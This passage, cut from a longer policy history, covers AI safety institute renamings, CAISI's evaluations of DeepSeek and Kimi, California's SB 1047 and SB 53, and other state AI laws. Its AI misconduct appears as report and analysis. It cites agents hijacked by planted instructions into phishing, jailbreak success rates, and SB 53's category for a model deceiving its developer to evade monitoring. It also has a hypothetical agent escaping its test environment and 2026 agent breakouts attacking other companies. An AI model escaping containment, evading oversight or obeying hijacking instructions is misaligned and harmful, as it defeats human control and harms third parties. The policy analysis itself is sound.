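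Other parts of the plan moved in the opposite direction. It ordered the removal of topics such as misinformation and diversity from NIST's risk framework, and directed CAISI to study Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". It also left the choice between an open and a closed release to developers. In 2024, Britain had at least asked whether open release should be limited for models with some capabilities.

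They said Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This was more accurate than the White House's claim in January that the order had imposed onerous control, because the requirements it had imposed were for reporting.

Groups that wanted more attention to severe risks were fairly pleased with the plan. LawAI, a legal research organisation, found three elements useful: the passages on weapons risks, the work on interpretability and control, and the emphasis on standards from CAISI and other agencies. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote in *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* that some provisions would "increase oversight and mitigate risks", but thought the sections on state laws and "objective" language models might deepen party divisions.

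All of these were recommendations to federal agencies. They placed no duty on frontier developers, and a White House plan cannot appropriate money. On the four tests for whether a framing has taken hold, the plan used strong official wording on security and standards and assigned CAISI many tasks, but it did not settle who would pay for them.

### What the testers published

CAISI's publications show what changed more clearly than either minister's speech. NIST lists the office's output under both names. The entries from before June 2025 include two pre-deployment evaluations done jointly with the British institute, and 2024 draft guidelines meant to help developers assess and reduce risks. In the later entries, the individual models that CAISI evaluated are Chinese.

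The first of these evaluations came out on 30 September 2025 and concerned DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model had drawn worldwide attention early that year. CAISI's staff compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these main results:

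- The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.
- That DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a trick to get past a model's safeguards. The American models answered 8%.
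- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

Tests for hijacking and jailbreaking are ordinary safety research, and Biden's institute could have run them. A developer choosing a model for an agent that reads email would want to know which models are easier to hijack. The American models' low score against one common jailbreaking technique does not mean that a determined attacker would fail. Kyle had reported in February that the British institute could get around the safeguards of every model it tested.

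The evaluators also measured cost and popularity, which are not risks. NIST wrote in a heading that DeepSeek models cost more than comparable American ones, but it reported this for only one American model, which cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. It also reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Lutnick called the study an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "American AI dominates". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) highlighted the words "adversary AI".

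A government laboratory has a conflict of interest when its minister wants it to show that domestic products are winning, even if every measurement is honest. The next evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* from December 2025, is somewhat reassuring. It covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and contains no quotation from a minister. The staff found the model weaker overall than leading American models, but they also published its score of 93.1% on one set of mathematics problems, which beat all of those models, including GPT-5 at 91.8%. They judged it more capable than earlier open-weight models (ones that anyone can download and run), such as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

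They also tested carefully for censorship. The model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English. Kyle had removed questions about models' political slant from the British institute's work that February. American officials were now testing for political slant, but only in Chinese models.

The series continued into 2026 with studies including NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*. Chinese developers often publish their model weights, so CAISI can test those models without permission. The studies therefore can't show whether American companies were still giving the government access to their models before release.

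Evidence from OpenAI and NIST suggests that the institutes continued their earlier work after they were renamed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published on 12 September, described the company's continuing work with both. CyberScoop reported that this work had covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities and had since expanded to attacks on OpenAI's agents. OpenAI said that the American testers had helped to identify two new vulnerabilities. Later that month, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirmed that the two governments' institutes had worked together on this, and credited the Action Plan with giving CAISI the job. It also said that CAISI had been helping American developers with security "for the last year", which means the work began under the Biden administration.

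Cooperation with developers continued, but the way the public learned about it changed. NIST referred readers to OpenAI's and Anthropic's own blog posts for details of what the testers had found, while CAISI published its own benchmark scores for DeepSeek. Testing American models privately and Chinese models publicly will tend to give readers a flattering picture of the American ones, whether or not that picture is accurate.

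### The network becomes a network for measurement

The institutes' international network met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on 9 December, the members confirmed there that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The ten members, including the United States, were the same as at its launch a year earlier.

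The government cited "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development, reasons too general to explain the choice of name. At its launch, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) had described its members as technical organisations that "aim to advance AI safety". By the end of 2025, the two best-known members no longer had "safety" in their titles, and Washington was officially hostile to vague international codes and burdensome foreign rules. The network may have chosen to emphasise measurement because Washington could still support it. This is an inference, since no member has publicly explained the choice, but MLex's headline, *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, linked the change to the earlier renamings.

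The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, again emphasised trust, saying "Trust in AI isn't a choice – it's a necessity". His department linked public trust to adoption, jobs and innovation.

Some institutes kept "safety" in their names. When the network met in Seoul in 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still referred to the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. The French member was the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security. Membership did not require dropping the word, so London and Washington did so by choice.

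The network's output in 2026 suited its new name. Its first guidance document, for third-party evaluators (outside organisations that test models), covered how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities before concluding that it lacks them, and decide what records to keep. Members also published papers on open questions, including one in which Canada's institute argued that evaluators should share as much as possible about their methods while withholding test material on weapons and details of successful jailbreaks. Governments can support this work whether they are worried about loss of control or market share, because it is useful to anyone who tests models.

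### Whether the names protected the work or narrowed it

Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called the American change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from lawmakers of both parties, industry and the public. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all".

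The American record offers some support for each view. Trump had revoked the order that gave the institute its tasks, and Vance had declined to talk about AI safety in front of world leaders, which left an office called the AI Safety Institute vulnerable. Seven weeks after the name changed, the White House had given the office a long list of tasks. It also kept testing American models for weapons and cyber risks with the British. But Lutnick had the authority to close the office, so if he wanted to keep it, the new name mainly protected it from other people in his own party. Nobody can say how it would have fared under the old name.

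Carvao is right about the additions, because an institute that spends its time measuring the market share of Chinese models and opposing other countries' regulations has less time to examine whether the newest American model is dangerous.

The case that renaming protected the institute is weaker in Britain, where the institute was in no obvious danger. The government had backed it, and Kyle boasted that it had the largest team of its kind in any government. The press interpreted the change in nearly opposite ways. MLex's *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) described a broader role, with crime added to the more existential risks. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* said the institute would drop "bias, free speech and the risks of AI" for cybersecurity and crime. MLex was more accurate on severe risks, since Kyle kept weapons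 and loss of control in the remit, but Computing was right that bias had been dropped.

In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that the partnership with the defence laboratory showed the government was turning towards the use of frontier AI in defence. It warned that these systems carry security risks, including cyber vulnerabilities. Neither the "protected" nor the "narrowed" reading fully captures this objection. If testers find such flaws, a security institute is well placed to tell the military, but it may find it harder to say publicly that a ministry it works with should not be using the system.

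Kyle's new name for the British institute, the AI Security Institute, was still in use in 2026. CAISI, whose funding was unsettled, was renamed again that autumn.

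## September 2024 to September 2025: California moves from SB 1047 to SB 53

Neither of the renamed institutes could impose requirements on developers, but California's legislature could, and it tried twice. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed its first bill on frontier models, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), on 29 September 2024. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, which *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) describes as the first law in any American state aimed specifically at advanced AI. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both bills. They cover many of the same companies and differ mostly in what they require those companies to do.

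### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold Biden had used for his reporting duty, if the training cost over $100 million. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) later summarised what developers of such models would have had to do:

- before training: put cybersecurity safeguards in place, be able to shut the whole system down, and take reasonable measures to prevent "critical harm"
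- before release: assess whether the model could cause or materially enable such harm, keep the results, and make reasonable efforts to add safeguards
- at release: withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk
- throughout: use an outside auditor to check compliance, and show the Attorney General unredacted records on request

A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have issued guidance, set standards for the audits and updated the list of models covered. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

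SB 1047 would also have let the state seek penalties if a model caused deaths, injuries or property damage, or put the public in imminent danger. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat offence. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, that is $10 million and then $30 million. The Attorney General could also have asked a court for damages or an injunction. The bill went well beyond Biden's reporting duty and Britain's voluntary approach.

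Technology companies called SB 1047 an innovation killer and lobbied hard against it (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). They had a particular reason to fight it: with no federal law in place, the bill would in effect have set the national standard. Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Elon Musk and some prominent AI researchers supported it (Los Angeles Times, 2025, *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety*). Anthropic gave it cautious support. Business groups also argued that the bill had the wrong target, since small firms can build risky models too.

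SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody can test the prediction that it would have killed innovation. The worry had some basis, because a developer would have had to judge for itself what counted as "reasonable", with tens of millions of dollars at stake if a court later disagreed. But the bill covered only companies that could spend more than $100 million on training one model, so it would not have affected start-ups and university researchers unless they bought computing from a cluster that had to check its customers.

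### The veto

Newsom (2024) began his *SB 1047 Veto Message* by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not the model worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. British ministers had made a similar case for regulating AI by its use in 2022, and by February 2024 had partly retreated from it for the most capable models. The argument is much stronger for a hiring tool than for a model that can help a novice make a pathogen.

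Newsom's remaining reason for the veto was that rules should be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He cited the US AI Safety Institute, whose guidance was meant to guard against "demonstrable risks". Trump's officials used the same phrase when they renamed the institute the following year.

He did not accept all of the industry's arguments. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and said that California might well have to act alone if Congress did nothing. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to the technology industry's objections. That may be right, but in his veto message he wrote about the bill's design, and his motives are not on record.

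### The expert report

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In June 2025 they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* and described their approach as "trust but verify".

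Biden's officials and British ministers had talked about whether customers would trust AI products, whereas the Californian experts asked how far the state should trust the companies. Developers know more about their models than any official does, so it makes sense to let them design their own precautions, as long as someone can check their claims.

The experts wanted disclosure partly because it would produce evidence. The International AI Safety Report had described an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which rules based on thin evidence may turn out useless, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. If developers publish how they test their models and report what goes wrong, legislators can write the next law with better evidence. As a warning, the experts cited the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and concealed it.

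The experts recommended several kinds of disclosure. Developers would explain their safety practices and have to report incidents, and users could report incidents voluntarily. Whistleblowers might get protection for reporting dangers even if no law had been broken. The experts also advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with tools such as search engines.

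They wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" because companies can distort evidence even when it is available, and they wanted independent checks on the industry's claims. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation later used that line to criticize the finished law in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025).

### How SB 53 lost its audits

Senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025. On 9 July he expanded it to put the experts' recommendations into law, crediting their "trust, but verify" approach in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Over the summer he then cut it back "to address opposition concerns", in the words of the committee's staff, whose 11 September analysis lists the changes. The table compares the main ones with SB 1047.

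| | SB 1047 | SB 53 in summer 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | required | required from 2030 | not required |
| Money threshold | $100 million to train the model | $100 million in yearly revenue | $500 million in yearly revenue, for the fuller duties |
| Largest civil penalty | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for a repeat | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Who could change the scope | a new state board | the Attorney General | the Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

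Wiener also took contractors out of the whistleblower protections, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm, and kept companies' assessments of the models they use internally private. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, argued that the law had traded away safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. The changes support his argument, since most of what Wiener removed belonged to the "verify" half of the experts' slogan, and the audits were the biggest loss.

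The Senate approved the bill 37 to 0 before the July expansion. It approved the final text 29 to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### Whom the Act covers

SB 53 is officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and its full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

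Published accounts often get these figures wrong. Tran writes that the Act applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but later explains correctly that smaller developers have lighter duties. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* gives fines of up to $10 million for repeated violations. The limit is $1 million per violation, and $10 million was the maximum before the last amendments.

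SB 53's scope is hard to reconcile with the veto of SB 1047. Newsom had rejected SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest models, but he then signed a bill that kept the same computing threshold and added a revenue threshold. The expert group had advised against that kind of threshold, citing the Chinese firm DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model. SB 53 also applies to large models regardless of how they are used, which Newsom had also objected to in SB 1047. The real change was in how much the state required of the companies. Legislators did acknowledge in the Act that smaller firms' models might eventually need their own law, and they directed the Department of Technology to recommend better definitions every year.

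### What they have to do

A large frontier developer has to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it handles catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

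The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it does then, whether it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of using its own models in-house. The law sets no minimum standard for any of the ten, but the company must comply with the framework it writes. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

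That obligation distinguishes SB 53 from the voluntary commitments of 2023 and is close to what Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked for after the Paris summit.

Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Smaller developers only have to give basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can meet this requirement with the "system cards" that many already publish, if these contain the required information.

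Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to disasters, a summary of any assessment of the risks from their internal use of models. They do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The provision is useful because a model can cause harm inside a company long before its release, but the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

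SB 53 adds protection for employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Frontier developers cannot silence or punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or their own superiors. Large developers must also set up an anonymous reporting channel and give whoever made a report monthly updates on their response. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

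Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised how few people SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover. They exclude contractors who attack a model to find its flaws and engineers on other teams who happen to learn of a danger. Those engineers keep their older right under state labour law to report violations, including violations of SB 53. But they lack the new protection for reporting a grave danger that breaks no rule, which is the gap the expert group had pointed out.

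The Act also has a section on CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for research. The governor's press release lists it under "Innovation", and it is the only part of SB 53 that would directly help anyone build AI. The cluster is still only planned. A consortium of 14 unpaid members would design it and report by January 2027, and the section takes effect only if the Legislature funds it.

### A release and an incident

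Larkfield, an imaginary company, has $2 billion in yearly revenue and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. In its published framework, Larkfield promises to test every model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and to add safeguards if it finds that ability is serious.

On the day Larkfield releases the model, it publishes a system card summarising the cyber tests and one outside laboratory's part in them. No official approves the release. If Larkfield never ran the tests, it has broken its own framework and probably made a misleading statement, and the Attorney General can sue. If it ran them and truthfully reported a frightening result, the Act does not stop the release unless Larkfield's own framework would.

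Two months later, an agent built on the model breaks out of a test environment inside the company, gets into another firm's servers and copies some data. Repairs cost $5 million and nobody is hurt. The Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. someone gains access to the model's weights, alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
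3. the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury
4. the model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The break-in doesn't fit the first three, since nobody was hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion. It might fit the fourth if the agent hid what it was doing from Larkfield's monitors. If the agent simply found an open door, Larkfield probably has no duty to report the break-in.

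Now suppose the servers belonged to a hospital and a patient died. Because the loss of control caused a death, Larkfield has 15 days from discovering it to tell the Office of Emergency Services. If the agent is still running and more patients are in imminent danger, Larkfield must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state cannot use the Act to order Larkfield to shut the model down. The Act also does not penalise the death itself, though the family could still sue under ordinary law.

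If Larkfield reports late, a court can fine it up to $1 million, depending on how serious the violation is. Only the Attorney General can bring the case. A smaller company has to report the same incident by the same deadline, but the Act sets no fine if it doesn't, because the penalty clause names only large frontier developers.

### Who called it "light-touch"

People often describe SB 53 as a light-touch law, a label that comes from the Legislature's own staff. In its July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill took "a light-touch approach that focuses on transparency". By September, after the cuts, the committee's staff had changed this to "a very light-touch approach". British ministers had used the phrase in 2022 to promote their own policy, while the California staff used it more to describe the bill to legislators.

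Newsom instead presented SB 53 as a balance between protecting communities and letting the AI industry thrive. "This legislation strikes that balance," he said in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), adding that the law "builds public trust". The release opened by calling California a leader in "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, eight months after Trump revoked the Biden executive order that had those words in its title. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) called the law "a blueprint for well-balanced AI policies" at a time when there was no federal blueprint.

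Wiener talked of "commonsense guardrails to understand and reduce risk". In his statement to the committee, he said the bill would show that "safety does not stifle success", a more modest claim than Gina Raimondo's 2024 claim that safety produces innovation.

Anthropic's view was closest to the committee's. It praised the bill for relying on "disclosure requirements rather than the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". The free-market Reason Foundation also liked the lack of mandates, and headlined its article *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

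### Supporters and opponents

Encode Justice, a youth-led group, sponsored SB 53 with the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The registered supporters included the state's labour federation, the University of California, many AI safety organisations, and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology. Some of these groups worry about extinction and others about social media and teenagers, but they could all ask for transparency.

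Anthropic was the only major developer to openly support SB 53 before it passed. It told the committee that the bill would make the existing practices of Anthropic and its rivals a legal minimum, so no company could gain an advantage by dropping its safety disclosures. This is a good argument for such a law, because competition rewards companies that cut work their customers can't see. The argument also implies that the law required very little new work from Anthropic.

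OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against the bill, according to Tran. But after Newsom signed it, Meta told KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* that the law was "a positive step" towards balanced regulation. Cutting the duties also won over some opponents of SB 1047, including Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI.

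It did not win over the trade associations. The Chamber of Progress, a technology group, said developers would have to prepare for "hypothetical risks" when they should be addressing "actual, demonstrable harms". The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations asked for further amendments. They complained that:

- the revenue line would miss powerful models from small firms
- the bill did not make clear who was responsible when another company modified a model
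- criminals or foreign states might get hold of the risk summaries sent to the state
- a company could face a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error", with no time to correct it
- the facts might not be known within 15 days

The first of these is fair, and the expert group agreed with it. The last two are weaker, because a court would set the fine based on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million, and a developer can amend its report when it learns more.

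### Whether disclosure makes a model safer

The criticism from the other side was that a company can comply with SB 53 and still be dangerous. In November 2025 ARI called the Act "a good first step for transparency" but a poor model for a federal law. It objected that the state had no systematic way to check whether companies kept their promises, and would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. A company could also promise almost nothing, or publish a weaker promise later. ARI wrote that even if a company found that a model already in use posed a catastrophic risk, the Act "contains no requirement to mitigate that risk in any way".

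That last claim is slightly too strong, because the framework has to explain how the company applies mitigations, and the company has to follow it. But ARI is right about a company that writes a bad framework, since the duty is only as good as the framework. ARI's briefing also quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

The fullest reply came a year later in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie paper on how to put SB 53 into practice. It argued that nobody yet knows enough to write good technical rules, so the first job of a law is to produce evidence. If legislators act too soon, they may entrench rules that don't work. The paper added that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". Cuéllar, a co-author, had helped to lead the expert report and has since joined Anthropic, so the paper is partly a defence by people with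 a stake in the approach. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the same strategy of starting with structured transparency and building up evidence.

The reply answers ARI's complaint about missing standards quite well but is weaker on verification, because unchecked evidence is not much use for writing the next law. It also depends on the state learning of incidents, and the last amendments had narrowed what companies must report.

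### The first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. That February, Wiener called the law pro-innovation and said that it was too soon to judge and that audits might return under the next governor. The Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its reporting system and was giving companies an interim contact, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers.

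Little is public about what companies have filed since. The incident reports are confidential, and the first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. It is also unclear whether the Attorney General has brought a case. A lack of fines could mean that companies were complying or that nobody had checked.

The better test came from outside the reporting system in 2026, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and attacked other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that the Act sets a high bar for reporting and listed the reportable cases as deaths, injuries and the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". The article left out the Act's category for deceptive models, which might have covered some of these attacks. Still, Newsom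 evidently thought the definition of a reportable incident was too narrow. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend changes that would add loss-of-control incidents "such as the Hugging Face attack", according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

Nine days earlier he had signed two laws on AI auditors. One creates a voluntary state credential for organisations that verify AI systems. The other requires auditors who check compliance with state laws to register with the state from 2029. Neither law requires developers to have an audit, so the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says an audit may help a company limit its liability, which gives companies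 some reason to buy one.

Newsom's September order went further. It asked for advice on placing independent verifiers inside frontier companies, having them check the documents that SB 53 requires, and creating a "kill switch" for frontier models. Two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill that required outside audits and a shutdown capability. He now spoke of oversight "before it's too late", although he still mentioned "responsible innovation" when he signed the auditor laws. CalMatters noted that he was a likely 2028 presidential candidate and that the public was alarmed, so he had political reasons for the change as well as new evidence.

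The recommendations came out on 18 November 2026. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), which reproduces much of the governor's announcement, says that they would:

- let the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies
- require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment
- expand incident reporting
- let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency
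- let it cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input

*Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reported that the state presented the package as a way to close a "gap" in federal oversight. New York and Illinois had by then passed laws similar to SB 53, and Trump was trying to stop states from regulating AI at all. The new proposals go beyond SB 1047 in places. For example, they would cap self-improvement, which that bill did not. They will not take effect unless the Legislature passes them. In September, Newsom suggested holding a special session to consider them.

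## May 2025 to September 2026: other states build on SB 53 and Washington tries to override them

While Senator Wiener was still working on SB 53, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing laws of that kind. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium*. The moratorium covered state laws that would "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, but not laws that made AI easier to build or use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It therefore applied to rules on biased hiring tools as well as rules on frontier models, and Congress had no federal safety law ready to replace them.

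The proposed moratorium on state AI enforcement was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, and two of Trump's technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Its opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*.

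Senate Republicans weakened the ban to try to save it. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that their version would only have kept states that regulated AI from drawing on a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Ted Cruz of Texas then agreed with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican who worried about the ban's effect on children's safety and privacy laws, to cut the ban to five years and exempt some state laws. During a night of budget votes, Blackburn withdrew from the deal and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell on an amendment to remove the ban. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July 2025, according to the Senate Daily Press Gallery's log (2025). Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted no.

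The 99-1 margin exaggerates how much senators disliked the idea. Cruz voted to remove the ban hours after negotiating to keep one. Cantwell didn't rule out federal rules. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, she said the vote let Congress work on a national framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership" in AI. Both sides therefore claimed to be helping the country lead.

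### The order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that tried to achieve some of what the Senate had refused to pass into law. He called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard for AI and complained of "a patchwork of 50 different regimes", which he said was especially hard on start-ups. That complaint has some force against laws that cover every business using AI, as Colorado's did, but much less against SB 53, whose fuller duties begin at $500 million in yearly revenue.

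A president cannot repeal a state law, so Trump relied on indirect tools, which the law firm Lathrop GPM and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describe:

- The Attorney General had to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to work out which state laws conflicted with federal policy.
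- States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband programme, the money not spent on building networks.
- Trump's advisers had to draft a federal law that would displace conflicting state ones.

The order exempts state laws on child safety, data-centre and computing infrastructure, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions limit only what Trump's advisers would ask Congress to override in the draft law, so the task force could still sue over a child-safety law. The order does not exempt laws on catastrophic risk, the subject of SB 53.

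Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), responded that the president had no authority to eliminate state laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission had no such power. By late November no court had ruled on the task force's efforts or the commission's theory.

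Political pressure produced quicker results. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia had proposed HB 286, which closely resembled SB 53. It had the same computing and revenue thresholds and would have required public safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. It went further than SB 53 by requiring child protection plans for popular chatbots. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A house committee had approved HB 286 without dissent, but it died in the senate. Staff in Sacramento had called very similar duties "very light-touch", so the White House was objecting to mild rules as well as heavy ones. Part of the bill dealt with child safety, which Trump had exempted from his request to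 Congress.

Colorado is a less clear case. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying the people affected. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits probably added pressure, but Colorado's legislators had postponed the original Act before Trump signed his order.

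### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before California finished SB 53. That version was closer to the bill Newsom had vetoed. It would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, shortly after Trump's order, on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it to resemble SB 53. In early 2026 they dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

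The amended Act still differs from SB 53 in a few ways. Developers in New York have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and large developers must keep the state informed about who owns them. Officials can also write detailed rules to carry out the Act. Unlike SB 53, it has no whistleblower protections, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

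Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). He said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling, according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

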